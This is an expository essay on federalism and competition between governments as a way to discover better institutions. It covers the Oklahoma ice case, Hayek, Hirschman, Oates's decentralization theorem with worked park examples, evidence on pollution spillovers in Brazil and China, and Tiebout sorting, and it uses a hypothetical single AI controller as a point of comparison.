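# Federalism and competition between governments as ways of discovering better institutions

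## What it means for competing governments to discover better institutions

Federalism is a constitutional division of powers between a central government and lower governments. One of several reasons its defenders give for it is that many governments trying different rules may together find and correct mistakes that a single government would miss. The same reasoning extends to separate countries, which also write different laws, watch one another and compete for people and money. A "jurisdiction" is any territory whose government can set at least some of its own rules, whether a town, state, province or country.

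The usual reference for the idea is a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), which American judges and economists still quote. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, cite earlier statements by James Bryce in 1888 and Harold Laski in 1921.

### The Oklahoma ice case

A 1925 Oklahoma law required anyone who made, sold or distributed ice to have a licence from the state's Corporation Commission, which regulated public utilities. Applicants had to prove at a hearing that the area needed more ice, and the commission could refuse if the plants already licensed there met the demand. The New State Ice Company held a licence for Oklahoma City and had put $500,000 into its business. A man named Liebmann bought land in the city and started building a rival plant without applying for a licence. The company sued to stop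 him, lost in two lower courts, and appealed.

It lost again. Justice George Sutherland, writing for a majority of six, held that making ice was an ordinary private business like baking or shoemaking. The Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away liberty or property without due process of law, therefore protected Liebmann's right to enter it. Sutherland wrote of the licence rule that "the aim is not to encourage competition, but to prevent it." He said Oklahoma could not justify the law by calling it an experiment, because a state may not give up basic liberties to conduct one.

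Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, joined by Justice Harlan Stone. Most of the opinion is about the ice business. Ice melts and costs a lot to ship, so each plant served a small area, and most towns had one supplier. According to testimony, the localities with even "a semblance of competition" had at most 235,000 of the state's two million people. Where two plants did compete, they tended to cut prices until one of them failed. Oklahoma had regulated ice companies for 17 years before it tried licensing, and Brandeis thought that judges who found the law unwise should not overrule a legislature that knew the local conditions. In a famous passage, he called it a happy feature of the federal system that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose ..." and try new social and economic policies at no risk to the other states.

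Brandeis was openly defending a law to keep a competitor out. The law fostered monopoly, he wrote, and "That, indeed, is its design." His position is consistent with support for competition among governments, because a state can learn something useful by limiting competition among ice companies. But Liebmann's plant was also an experiment, testing whether Oklahoma City could support another ice company, and Oklahoma's experiment consisted of forbidding it. The majority protected experiments by firms at the expense of experiments by states, and Brandeis would have done the reverse.

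The Court has never overruled the decision. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* describes it as effectively superseded, because later decisions gave legislatures the latitude Brandeis wanted them to have.

### Discovery as a loop

A laboratory is only part of what Brandeis needed. If Oklahoma finds something out and nobody else hears of it, or nobody acts on it, the other states are no wiser. For competing governments to discover better rules, four things have to happen in turn:

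1. Governments differ. At least one of them adopts a rule that the others lack.
2. Results become visible to residents, to other governments, or to both.
3. People or governments respond. They move away, vote, protest, imitate or repeal.
4. Good rules spread, and governments drop bad ones.

Oklahoma's ice law got only partway through this process. As far as Brandeis could tell, Oklahoma was the first state to treat ice as a public utility. Customers reportedly filed 375 formal complaints against ice companies in 1924, the year before the law passed. Witnesses testified that service then improved, and that deliveries to rural communities without their own ice plants had developed almost entirely since the law passed.

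That evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of it came from the secretary of an association of ice companies, which stood to gain from a law that shut out new competitors. Liebmann's lawyers answered that the companies could have made the same improvements without the law. Demand was also growing regardless of the law. The secretary of a national trade association put consumption at 712 pounds per person in 1919 and 1,157 in 1929. Separating the law's effect from the general trend would require comparing Oklahoma with a similar state that had no such law, and neither opinion makes that comparison.

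Even so, other states responded. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, and legislators introduced bills in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Brandeis learned of the bills from an ice-industry journal, which suggests that the industry was tracking them. He gave no reason to think that Arkansas had studied Oklahoma's results before acting, and diffusion does not require such study. Andrew Karch, writing for the Center for the Study of Federalism in 2024, warns that bad ideas can spread and crowd out good ones when competition or imitation drives the copying.

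In the end, courts decided which ice laws survived. The Arkansas supreme court struck down that state's limit on entry into the ice business but left its regulation of ice prices standing. The U.S. Supreme Court then struck down Oklahoma's limit on entry as well. Both courts ruled on constitutional grounds, so the limits fell before anyone had established whether they worked. The question was also becoming less important, because by the time several states had compared the results of licensing ice plants, fewer and fewer households would have needed their ice. American manufacturers made 75,000 household refrigerators in 1925, and dealers sold 965,000 in 1931.

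### Hayek's two claims

The standard argument for letting governments compete, rather than asking a competent ministry to work out the best rule, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. He granted that some of it is scientific, and that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best of that. The rest is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship, or a surplus that someone could use during a shortage. A central planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions belong with the "man on the spot", who can learn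 what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economize without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

That argument assumes that somebody already has the knowledge. Hayek (2002) went further in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a 1968 lecture, arguing that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused. Nobody would hold a race if they knew the winner in advance. So competition is worth having only where its outcome is unpredictable, and it does good by upsetting somebody's plans.

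Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes the claim that competition uses dispersed knowledge from the stronger claim that it creates new knowledge. If the knowledge governments need were only scattered, a central government might hope to solve the problem by getting better at gathering it. But if the knowledge does not exist until someone has tried a rule, someone must run the trial. The stronger claim therefore shows that trials are necessary, but not who should run them.

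Hayek also conceded that where competition is useful, nobody can measure how much it has missed, because nobody knows beforehand what there is to find. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than those that don't, and he thought the history of civilization justified answering "emphatically in the affirmative". He may be right, but these societies differ in many other ways, and a conclusion about civilization as a whole is little help in deciding whether Oklahoma and Kansas should have separate ice laws.

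### From firms to governments

Hayek applied this reasoning to whole societies. Law & Liberty's *Hayekian Sifting* quotes him to the effect that new practices survived because the groups that followed them prospered and grew, whether or not anyone understood why. *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Vanberg and Kerber, 1994) draws an explicit parallel between markets and jurisdictions, and treats the desirability of the outcomes as a further question. That is sensible, since a process can create knowledge and still reward the wrong things. The parallel is useful, but it fails in several respects.

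Governments don't have market prices to show them whether a policy works. An ice company that treats its customers badly loses sales if it has a rival. Oklahoma's legislature collects taxes whether or not its law regulating ice companies works, and no single number measures what the law is worth. Governments have to rely on elections, people moving away and comparisons with their neighbours. All of these are slow, and the first two reflect people's views of many policies at once, since a family that leaves Oklahoma because of its ice law also leaves its schools and courts.

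Competing governments also discover a different kind of knowledge from markets. Hayek thought that markets discover temporary, particular facts, while science looks for general ones. Brandeis's state laboratories are like science in this respect, because a result from Oklahoma helps Kansas only if it holds in Kansas too. But Hayek was willing to leave general knowledge to experts. His argument from dispersed knowledge is a better case for fitting rules to local conditions. Even there, it proves less than some of its supporters want, because a state government is also distant from people with local knowledge, such as a farmer whose milk is warm.

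A firm that loses money for long enough closes, but most governments that fail carry on. They can protect themselves in ways an ice company cannot, such as closing the border or censoring news of how the neighbours live. There are also very few governments. The United States had 48 states in 1929, when the census counted 4,110 establishments whose main product was ice. With so few trials, a good result may be due more to luck than to the rule being tried.

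Finally, Wagner (2015), in *Design vs. Emergence in a Theory of Federalism*, calls it problematic to think of federalism as competition among governments, because constitution-makers typically lay out a federal system in advance, while the structure of a market emerges and keeps changing as people compete. The ice case supports this point. Nobody could found a forty-ninth state to try a better ice law, and a national court decided whether Oklahoma's experiment could continue.

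### Exit and voice

If prices do not show governments how well their institutions work, people have to. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman divided their options into exit and voice. Exit means leaving a jurisdiction, or moving money or a firm out of it, because another offers better terms. Voice means trying to change a government from within by voting, protest or argument. Hirschman thought that economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) examines the role of exit in politics.

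The simplest case comes from the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described in 1944. When a chief demanded too much or failed to find food in hard times, families left for a band they believed was better managed. This looks like competition between governments on a small scale, but it is less clear that anyone's management improved. Albert Hirschman wanted to know whether bands that lost members noticed and corrected their mistakes, but he found little evidence in the anthropology. After a quarrel, those who stayed may simply have been glad to see the others go. He inferred that some correction must have taken place, because otherwise the losing bands would have kept shrinking until they all merged into one. But he saw that the bands might also have stayed separate because they work badly above a certain size.

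Exit can help the person who leaves without teaching the government anything. It can even make it harder for the government to learn, because, as Hirschman observed, voice tends to remain weak where people settle their grievances by leaving. Departures are evidence that something was wrong, but a government learns the details through voice, such as petitions.

Some people can also leave more easily than others. Advocates of markets have praised "voting with one's feet" as more efficient than politics, and Charles Tiebout built an influential model of local government on it in 1956. Hirschman replied that in modern societies people's ability to leave depends on income and wealth, and in the United States on race as well. Movable wealth can leave more easily. Montesquieu noticed in the eighteenth century that cash, bills of exchange, company stock and ships could pass from one country to another,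 while land could not, and Hirschman treats this mobility as a restraint on the state. But a government that fears exit will attend most closely to those who can leave most easily, and they may not be the people its bad rules hurt most.

### One authority over everything

Discovering better institutions through competition requires other jurisdictions that people can move to, or at least observe. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the opposite case a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A single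 AI controller is a singleton in which one AI system, or one group commanding it, has final authority over all jurisdictions and no rival can resist it.

Bostrom saw large advantages in a good singleton, chiefly an end to arms races and other failures of coordination. But a bad singleton, he said, would lack the mechanisms that operate when an ordinary state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Rivals may overtake or invade such a state, some of its people may emigrate, inventions from abroad may reach it, and would-be reformers can point to a happier country as a model.

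A singleton need not be uniform. Bostrom allowed that one might contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, and that a good one might deliberately maintain a range of different societies as insurance. Ordinary central governments already allow some variety by testing policies in particular areas. Cai and Treisman point out that a country can run local experiments without federalism, although Brandeis's remark about sparing the rest of the country seems to imply otherwise. Leonid Brezhnev authorized economic experiments in particular regions of the Soviet Union. A 2003 survey counted well over a hundred pilot schemes that the British government had run in selected areas during the previous five years. Brandeis himself wanted both "the States and the Nation" to have the power to experiment.

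A single AI controller could therefore set up fifty regions with fifty ice laws, and could choose its comparison regions in advance to avoid the confusion over whether Oklahoma's law or the national trend had improved the service. But the controller would decide what to measure and who saw the figures. Residents who moved to another region would still be under the same controller, and could complain only to an authority that nobody could replace. If the results went against a rule the controller favoured, no outsider could make it drop the rule. The question is which steps of the loop need truly separate governments and which need only varied trials.

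## The tradeoff between local preferences and cross-border effects

Governments might have good reason to adopt different rules even if nobody learned anything from the differences, because their residents want different things. A single policy for a farming county and a port city will suit at least one of them badly. But one government's policy can also help or harm people who live under another, as when a town's sewage flows down a river to the next town. Economists call these effects spillovers. The standard account of how to weigh local preferences against spillovers comes from the economist Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*.

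### The decentralization theorem

Oates's decentralization theorem concerns public goods that serve a particular area, such as parks and street lighting. It compares giving each district the amount that is efficient for its own residents with giving every district the same amount. Lockwood (2005), in *Fiscal Decentralization*, quotes Oates's conclusion that welfare will be "at least as high (and typically higher)" when each district gets its own efficient amount.

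The theorem assumes that there are no spillovers between districts, that the central government cannot provide the good more cheaply than the districts can, and that it supplies the same level everywhere. The result is then almost obvious. If each town already has the right amount of parkland for its residents, giving every town the same amount cannot improve matters.

Lockwood adds the opposite case, in which districts have identical preferences but affect each other. The central government does better in this case, because uniformity does no harm and the centre takes account of benefits to neighbours that each district would ignore. The choice is harder when districts have different preferences and also affect each other.

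### A worked example

Suppose that two towns provide parks, and that people in each town sometimes visit the other's. Town *i* has an amount of parkland *g_i*, and *a_i* measures how much its residents want. The spillover *s* is the benefit a town gets from each unit of parkland in the other town, *j*. Town *i*'s benefit, after paying for its own parks, is

*a_i·g_i − g_i²/2 + s·g_j*

A town that chooses for itself cannot affect the last term, so it adds parkland until another unit brings its own residents no net benefit, which happens at *g_i = a_i*. A central government that has to choose one level *g* for both towns maximizes their combined benefit, *(a_1 + a_2)g − g² + 2sg*. Its best choice is the average of *a_1* and *a_2*, plus *s*.

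Substituting these choices back in, total welfare under separate choice exceeds total welfare under the uniform policy by

*((a_2 − a_1)/2)² − s²*

So separate choice is better if and only if the spillover is less than half the gap between the two towns' values. If *a_1* is 4 and *a_2* is 8, the two arrangements tie at a spillover of 2. The last column of the table shows a third possibility, a central government that knows both values and can treat the towns differently.

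| Spillover *s* | Separate choice | Best uniform level | Informed centre that differentiates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

Separate choice and the uniform policy both give a total of 64, but they divide it differently. Under separate choice, the first town gets 24 and the second gets 40. Under the uniform policy, each town has 8 units of parkland, which is twice what the first town would choose, and the first town gets 16 while the second gets 48. The first town would therefore oppose centralization, and the second would favor it.

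The informed centre gives each town its own preferred amount plus the spillover, or 6 and 10 units when *s* is 2. The towns then get 26 and 42, so both are better off than when they chose separately. Their combined total is never lower than under the other two arrangements. It exceeds the total under separate choice by *s²*, the loss from ignoring the neighbours, and the total under the uniform policy by the square of half the gap between the towns' preferred amounts, the loss from ignoring local differences.

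### What follows if the centre need not be uniform

Oates's theorem therefore depends on the assumption that a central government provides the same level of public goods in every district. Without that assumption, the theorem gives no reason to prefer separate governments to a well-informed central authority that wants to serve every district and can treat them differently. Besley and Coate (2000) argue more generally, in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, that the disadvantages of centralization that earlier economists stressed disappear if governments are benevolent.

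Strict uniformity is also a false description of central governments. Lockwood cites a finding that American states with more seats in Congress per resident get more federal money per resident for local projects. In Britain, central government paid for about 60% of local government spending when he wrote, mainly through a grant set by a formula that used many demographic, social and economic facts about each area. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) concede in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that uniformity is not entirely realistic even within one city, where schools and policing vary between neighbourhoods, but defend it as a useful approximation.

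A more plausible version of the assumption is that the centre differentiates badly because it knows too little about each place, which is Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. This argument has some force, since a town asked how much parkland it wants at national expense has good reason to exaggerate. But the centre may not need to ask. Oates recommended matching grants, in which the central government adds to whatever a local government spends. If the centre in the example pays each town 2 for every unit of parkland, the towns choose 6 and 10 units, and total welfare reaches 68. The centre has to know the size of the spillover, but not how much either town likes parks.

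The grants cost 32. If the centre covers this by charging each town 16, the first town ends up with 22, less than the 24 it had when the towns chose separately, so a policy that raises the towns' combined total can still lose a vote.

The case for separate governments must therefore rest on something outside the theorem. The centre may lack information and be unable to obtain it through grants, or it may have the information but no incentive to act on it. It is also possible that nobody has the information yet, the situation Hayek's argument about discovery addresses. The example leaves out this last possibility because both towns already know what parks are worth to them. A single AI controller that knew the two values and acted to benefit both towns would get 68 as easily as any other informed authority.

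### Replacing uniformity with a legislature

Lockwood and, independently, Besley and Coate dropped the assumption of uniformity and looked to politics for the drawbacks of centralization. In both models, each district sends a representative to a national legislature, which can give districts different amounts but pays for everything from national taxes.

Lockwood (2002), in *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, assumes that each region has one possible project, such as an airport or a road. Representatives propose lists of projects to build and vote between two lists at a time, then hold a final vote between the winning list and building nothing. His later survey gives an example with three regions and no spillovers. The projects cost 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and are worth 1, 1 and 2 to the regions that get them. Separate governments would build only the third, for a net gain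 of 0.7.

The legislature builds the projects in the first two regions but not the third. Each region pays a third of the total cost, or about 0.77. The first two regions each get a project worth 1 and the third gets nothing, so the country as a whole loses 0.3. The first two regions choose each other as partners because their projects are the cheapest. People outside the third region would help pay for its project without benefiting from it, so the legislature would leave it out even if it were worth 200 to the people there. This failure is stranger than uniformity, since the legislature treats regions differently and still ignores how much each one values its project.

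The result depends on regions being unable to pay one another. Lockwood notes that if legislators could buy votes with money, they would choose the efficient projects, though this is usually illegal. Ordinary vote trading, in which legislators support one another's projects, does not lead them to choose the efficient projects in the cases he analyses.

In the version that Besley and Coate published in 2003, the legislature is assumed to cooperate and maximize the combined welfare of its members. Voters in each district elect someone who wants more public spending than they do themselves, because they know the other district will pay half the cost of whatever they get. Both districts do this, so both end up with too much. In the version that Lockwood's survey sets out, if the districts are identical and there are no spillovers, each elects a representative who values the public good twice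 as highly as its median voter does, and spending is double the efficient amount.

This changes Oates's answer for identical districts. In his framework, even a tiny spillover between them makes central government better, because they lose nothing from a uniform policy. Besley and Coate found that separate governments remain better until the spillover passes some threshold. Above that threshold, central government is better, partly because people who benefit from spending in both districts have less reason to disagree about where the money goes.

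These faults come from combining shared taxes with locally elected representatives. An AI controller with no legislature would not have them. But neither model covers a ruler whom no district elects, so neither gives any reason to think that such a ruler would try to maximize the districts' welfare.

### Larger spillovers need not favour the centre

Janeba and Wilson (2010) observe in *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition* that Oates, Lockwood, and Besley and Coate all imply that decentralization is more efficient only when spillovers are small enough. This doesn't imply that every increase in spillovers strengthens the case for centralization.

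Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, kept Oates's assumption that the centre provides the same amount in every district and showed that, for some preferences, a larger spillover reduces the centre's advantage. This happens because a spillover multiplies the benefit of whatever the districts provide, so a larger one does more good under the arrangement that provides more. If separate districts provide more than the centre would, the larger spillover helps them more.

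This cannot happen in the parks example above, where the uniform centre always provides at least as much parkland in total as the towns do. But suppose that the first town's benefit from its own parks, *4g − g²/2*, counts three times as much. The town still wants 4 units, but it now loses three times as much from having any other amount, so the centre sets a uniform level closer to 4. With no spillover, the centre provides 5 units in each town, or 10 in total, while the towns choosing separately provide 12. The advantage of separate choice is 6 at a spillover of zero and rises to 8 at a spillover of 2. It then shrinks, and the centre does better than separate choice once the spillover passes 6.

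Lockwood reached a similar conclusion by examining how a legislature chooses projects. In one of his examples, five regions share all costs equally, and each project benefits every other region by the same amount. When that benefit is 0.1, it is less than an outside region's one-fifth share of any project's cost, so a bare majority of three regions fund one another's projects. The result is slightly better than if each region decided for itself. When the benefit rises to just over 0.2, every region gains from the cheapest project, and a majority now prefers to build only that one. The larger spillovers thus lead the legislature to drop two projects, which makes centralization worse than letting each region decide.

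He also found that, contrary to what Oates had thought, greater differences between regions don't always strengthen the case for separate governments. A region may no longer want a project that still benefits its neighbours enough to justify building it. If the region decides for itself, it will cancel the project, whereas a central legislature may keep funding it.

These results show that centralizing can be the wrong choice even when spillovers are large, but they don't show how often. Agrawal and colleagues draw on Besley and Coate's two-district model to consider whether decentralization is worthwhile despite uncorrected spillovers. In that model, separate governments do better than a central one when spillovers are weak and worse when they are strong.

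### River pollution and county borders in Brazil

Applying any of this requires knowing how large spillovers are in practice. Comparing rivers that cross many borders with rivers that cross few can't settle this, because small and large counties tend to be in different sorts of places. Brazil allows a better test because it repeatedly redraws its county borders. The number of counties rose from 4,491 in 1990 to 5,507 in 2000, mostly because districts broke away to form their own. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak 2017) uses these splits to compare water quality at the same points on rivers before and after a border moved.

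Brazilian counties can fine polluters, control zoning and decide whether to tolerate riverbank settlements without sewers. A county that cares only about its own residents will be strictest where a river enters, since anything dumped there flows past all its residents downstream. Near the point where the river leaves, most of the harm falls on the next county. Pollution should therefore rise towards the downstream border, fastest just before it, and then level off or fall after the river crosses. Rivers that cross more borders should also be dirtier.

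The data were 5,989 paired observations from 372 pairs of neighbouring monitoring stations between 1990 and 2007. Borders changed around 191 of the pairs. Lipscomb and Mobarak measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen used up as organic matter such as sewage breaks down in a litre of water. They allowed for the season, the river basin, and each county's population and income.

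River pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% for each kilometre closer to the county's downstream border. Each additional border between two monitoring stations raised it by about 3%. A typical county split adds one border and moves the point where the river leaves the county from 6 kilometres downstream of a station to 3. Together these changes raise pollution by about 9%, which brings the average station close to 4 milligrams per litre, above which water is not considered acceptable for recreation.

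Lipscomb and Mobarak tested whether growth could explain their result, since counties may split because they are growing, and growing places pollute more. When they controlled for whether a county had split and relied on differences in how far the border had moved, the estimated effect of an extra border rose to about 5%. They also looked at pollutants that come mostly from soil erosion, which a county cannot easily steer towards its neighbours, and found no strong sign of the same pattern.

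Another check was to pretend that the splits had happened earlier than they did. The rise in pollution towards the border disappeared, as it should have. In the check on the number of borders, however, each imaginary border still appeared to add about 2%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero but not far below the estimate for real borders. The evidence that counties push pollution towards their downstream edge is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much each new border adds to total pollution.

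Brazil has tried to deal with the problem through river basin committees, where counties, other levels of government and water users negotiate. The border pattern was absent where a committee was operating, though only 339 observations came from such places, and the places that formed committees may have differed in other ways. Lipscomb and Mobarak's estimates don't support their claim that the pattern also disappears where neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, because sharing a party changes the effect of a kilometre by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

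The study measured only pollution, so its results don't mean that the counties should not have split. A new county might pollute its neighbour's water and still run better schools for its own residents.

### Evidence from other countries

Studies elsewhere have also found that borders make pollution worse. *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman 2005) estimates that free riding by American states that had taken over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act made water quality 4% worse. *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* (Hatfield and Kosec) finds dirtier air in American metropolitan areas with more local governments. It uses natural topography to predict the number of governments in each area, which rules out the possibility that pollution affected that number. It also estimates that the extra pollution lowers house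 prices by at least 3%.

China provides the reverse of the Brazilian test. *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, a study presented at the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, covers more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. When a merger left a polluting firm in the middle of a township instead of at its edge, the firm received smaller subsidies and paid higher taxes, and land prices near the old border rose. Local officials had apparently been willing to support a polluter as long as much of its smoke drifted into neighboring townships.

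There is less evidence for the other side of the tradeoff, that local governments fit policy more closely to local preferences. Lockwood was surprised in 2005 by how few people had tested this. The best case he found was Bolivia, which gave more responsibility to local governments in 1994. Investment then shifted towards education and social services, and the shifts were larger where objective measures of need were greater. Surveys in Uganda and the Philippines found that the preferences of municipal officials matched those of local households, while those of provincial officials did not. The survey results fit the theory, but they don't show that residents get what they want.

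Countries have continued to decentralize. According to Agrawal and colleagues, state and local governments in the United States collected 47% of all tax revenue in 2019, up from 40% in 2000. The average share has also been rising in both richer and poorer countries. One reason they give is that voters frustrated by national gridlock want decisions made closer to home. This motive differs from wanting public services, such as parks, that better match local preferences.

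In their survey, Agrawal and colleagues treat spillovers as a real but often correctable problem. Matching grants can correct many of them while leaving decisions to local governments. In some models, local governments solve the problem themselves by making voluntary payments to one another, but Agrawal and colleagues regard these as "idiosyncratic exceptions" to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency.

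A country can also divide tasks between levels of government. Janeba and Wilson model a range of public goods, with the centre providing some and regions providing the rest. Regions in their model compete for investment by cutting taxes, which is a further drawback of decentralization, and the centre favours whichever regions control the legislature. In their main model, centralizing everything is never best. When regions provide only a few goods, they need little tax revenue, so tax competition does little damage.

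## Choosing a government by moving

To match its services to what residents want, a government has to find out what that is, but residents have a reason to hide it. The economist Paul Samuelson described this problem in 1954 for public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Suppose a town asks each household what street lighting is worth to it and taxes the household accordingly. A household can name a low figure, pay little, and still use the lights its neighbours paid for. If every household does this, the town puts up too few lights. Samuelson concluded that no system of prices could settle how much of a public good to provide.

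Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people can hide how much they want national goods such as defence to avoid paying for them, but that this need not be true of local goods. A family leaving the city for the suburbs compares schools, beaches, police and taxes, and picks the town whose combination it likes best. It cannot avoid paying for good schools by pretending not to want them, because it has to live in the town and pay its taxes to use them. A household's choice to move or stay therefore reveals what it wants, much as a purchase does in a shop. Economists call this process Tiebout sorting.

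According to Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, Charles Tiebout first raised the idea jokingly as a graduate student in the early 1950s. A few years later, a colleague at Northwestern University complained about the cost of local services in Evanston, Illinois. Tiebout asked why he didn't just move, and soon afterwards sent off his article on the idea.

### What the model assumes

Tiebout listed seven assumptions:

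1. People are fully mobile and move to whichever community suits them best.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs don't restrict the choice. Everyone might as well live on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm another community.
6. For each package of services, some population size gives the lowest cost per resident, because something such as land or beachfront is in fixed supply.
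7. Communities below that size try to attract people, and communities above it try to do the opposite.

The assumption about jobs fails most badly. *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (Rhode and Strumpf 2001) cites a national survey of American households that had moved in the previous year. Only 5% gave public services, including schools, as their main reason, while about half gave work, family or friends. Fischel fairly replies that once people have decided to move for some other reason, it takes almost no effort to ask about the schools. But a family that takes a job in Boston will ask only about Boston's suburbs, which weakens the third assumption as well as the fourth.

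People also know less than the model requires. In a survey of parents in Washington, D.C., reported in a chapter of the volume Fischel edited, those who had recently chosen charter schools held more mistaken beliefs about the quality of their schools than those who had not. Fischel replies that house prices follow school quality fairly closely, so some people must know how good the schools are. Communities can also affect one another, contrary to the model's assumption, as the Brazilian counties did when they let pollution build up towards their downstream borders.

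### Two towns and two kinds of household

Rhode and Strumpf add the cost of moving to the model. A small version of their model has two towns, Easton and Weston, with 100 households each. Easton starts with 60 households that want 8 units of parkland in their town and 40 that want 4, and Weston starts with the reverse. A household's loss is the square of the gap between what it wants and what its town provides. Each town minimizes its residents' combined loss by providing the average of what they want, which is 6.4 units in Easton and 5.6 in Weston.

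A household in Weston that wants 8 units loses 5.76 there and would lose 2.56 in Easton, so moving is worth 3.2 to it. Moving the other way is worth the same to a household in Easton that wants 4. If moving costs 3, these households start to move, and each move makes the next more attractive because it pulls the two towns' averages further apart. Eventually all 80 misplaced households have moved, Easton provides 8 units and Weston 4, and every household gets the amount it wants.

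| Cost of moving | Do the towns adjust? | Households that move | Parkland, Easton and Weston | Total loss | Loss plus moving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 6.4 and 5.6 | 768 | 768 |
| 3 | No | 80 | 6.4 and 5.6 | 512 | 752 |
| 3 | Yes | 80 | 8 and 4 | 0 | 240 |

When moving costs each household 4, nobody moves, even though a complete exchange would cost 320 in total and remove a loss of 768. The first household to move would pay 4 to gain 3.2, and no household can count on the others following.

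In the middle row, towns never change their policies, and people still gain by moving, though much less. Rhode and Strumpf show that this holds generally in their model, where a move raises total welfare even if governments ignore their residents entirely.

### Sorting people is not the same as improving governments

People who praise "voting with your feet" often conflate the claim that moving sorts people among existing options with the claim that the threat of losing residents makes governments improve what they offer or invent something better. Tiebout's model supports only the claim about sorting. In the model, the economic system "adopts" the local governments that happen to attract the right number of residents, and no government tries to "adapt to" what people want.

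The article assumes that towns produce their services at the lowest possible cost. A footnote defends this assumption by asserting that a city manager whose taxes are high compared with those of similar towns will soon be out of a job, partly because other towns' costs are on public record. That may well be true, but voters can compare towns and dismiss a manager without anyone moving.

The example shows that moving does little on its own. If Easton and Weston both waste a fifth of their revenue, the waste gives no one a reason to change towns. Households also can't move to get a good rule that no town has tried, and nothing in the model gives a government a reason to try one. Sorting doesn't even require separate governments, since households could sort themselves just as well if a single AI controller ran both towns.

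Evidence that the threat of exit improves governments is harder to find. A famous historical case is that of scholars who escaped censorship by moving between European states. For modern local government, the best-known study is by the economist Caroline Hoxby, who reported in 2000 that pupils did better in American metropolitan areas with more school districts to choose from. Jesse Rothstein reanalysed the data in 2007 and found that the result did not hold up under reasonable changes to the method. Hoxby disputed this, but a finding this contested is only weak support for competition between governments.

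### Communities that grew more alike

There is better evidence on sorting, and much of it is unfavourable. Rhode and Strumpf reasoned that if people chose where to live mainly for public services, American communities should have become more different from one another as moving became cheaper. Like-minded people would have moved to the same towns, and those towns' policies would have diverged, as Easton's and Weston's do.

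Moving became easier. The trip from New York to Chicago took two days in 1857 and less than three hours in 1999. A three-minute telephone call from New York to San Francisco cost almost $314 in 1915, in 1998 dollars, and less than a dollar by 1995, so people who moved could keep in touch with those they left behind. Americans also moved further. The share who had lived in a different county five years earlier rose from about 11% in 1940 to 19% in 1990.

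Yet communities became more alike on almost every measure. The table gives some of the results. Variation in spending is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The separation index is zero when every place has the same mix of people and one when different kinds of people live entirely apart.

| Measure | Early value | Late value |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between counties in education spending per person | 0.66 (1890) | 0.25 (1992) |
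| Separation of Black and other residents between municipalities | 0.72 (1870) | 0.57 (1990) |
| Separation of presidential votes between counties | 0.27 (1892) | 0.17 (1988) |
| Share of Black Americans living in majority-Black counties | 48% (1890) | 9% (1990) |

School taxes per person also converged, and their variation between municipalities fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992. In 1989, less than a fifth of the national inequality in family incomes was between municipalities and the rest was within them, so towns were far from being full of similar people.

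Rhode and Strumpf also examined the 92 municipalities of metropolitan Boston, which economists often treat as the model's ideal case. They found a clear long-run rise in separation only by race. The rise came entirely from the difference between the city and its suburbs, and they attribute it to discrimination rather than to tastes in public services.

They conclude that other forces overwhelmed Tiebout sorting, though they allow that some took place. This seems right, but a comparison over 140 years cannot control for everything else that changed. People's tastes may have converged, and states took over more of the cost of schools, which would bring local school taxes closer together regardless of where people lived. As a partial check, they compared 65 large metropolitan areas in 1980 and 1990. Municipalities differed more where commuting was more expensive, again the opposite of what the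 model predicts. The voting figures hold up less well today, because American counties have become much more divided in presidential elections since 1988.

### House prices, air quality and taxes

Other studies test the weaker claim that people respond to local services at all. The article attracted little interest until 1969, when Wallace Oates, who also formulated the decentralization theorem, compared house prices in 53 New Jersey municipalities. Other things being equal, houses were worth less where property taxes were higher and more where schools spent more per pupil, so buyers evidently considered both. But high prices for houses near good schools are also a sign that such schools are scarce. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar pointed out in 1974 that if enough communities offered good schools, nobody would have to pay extra to live in one of them.

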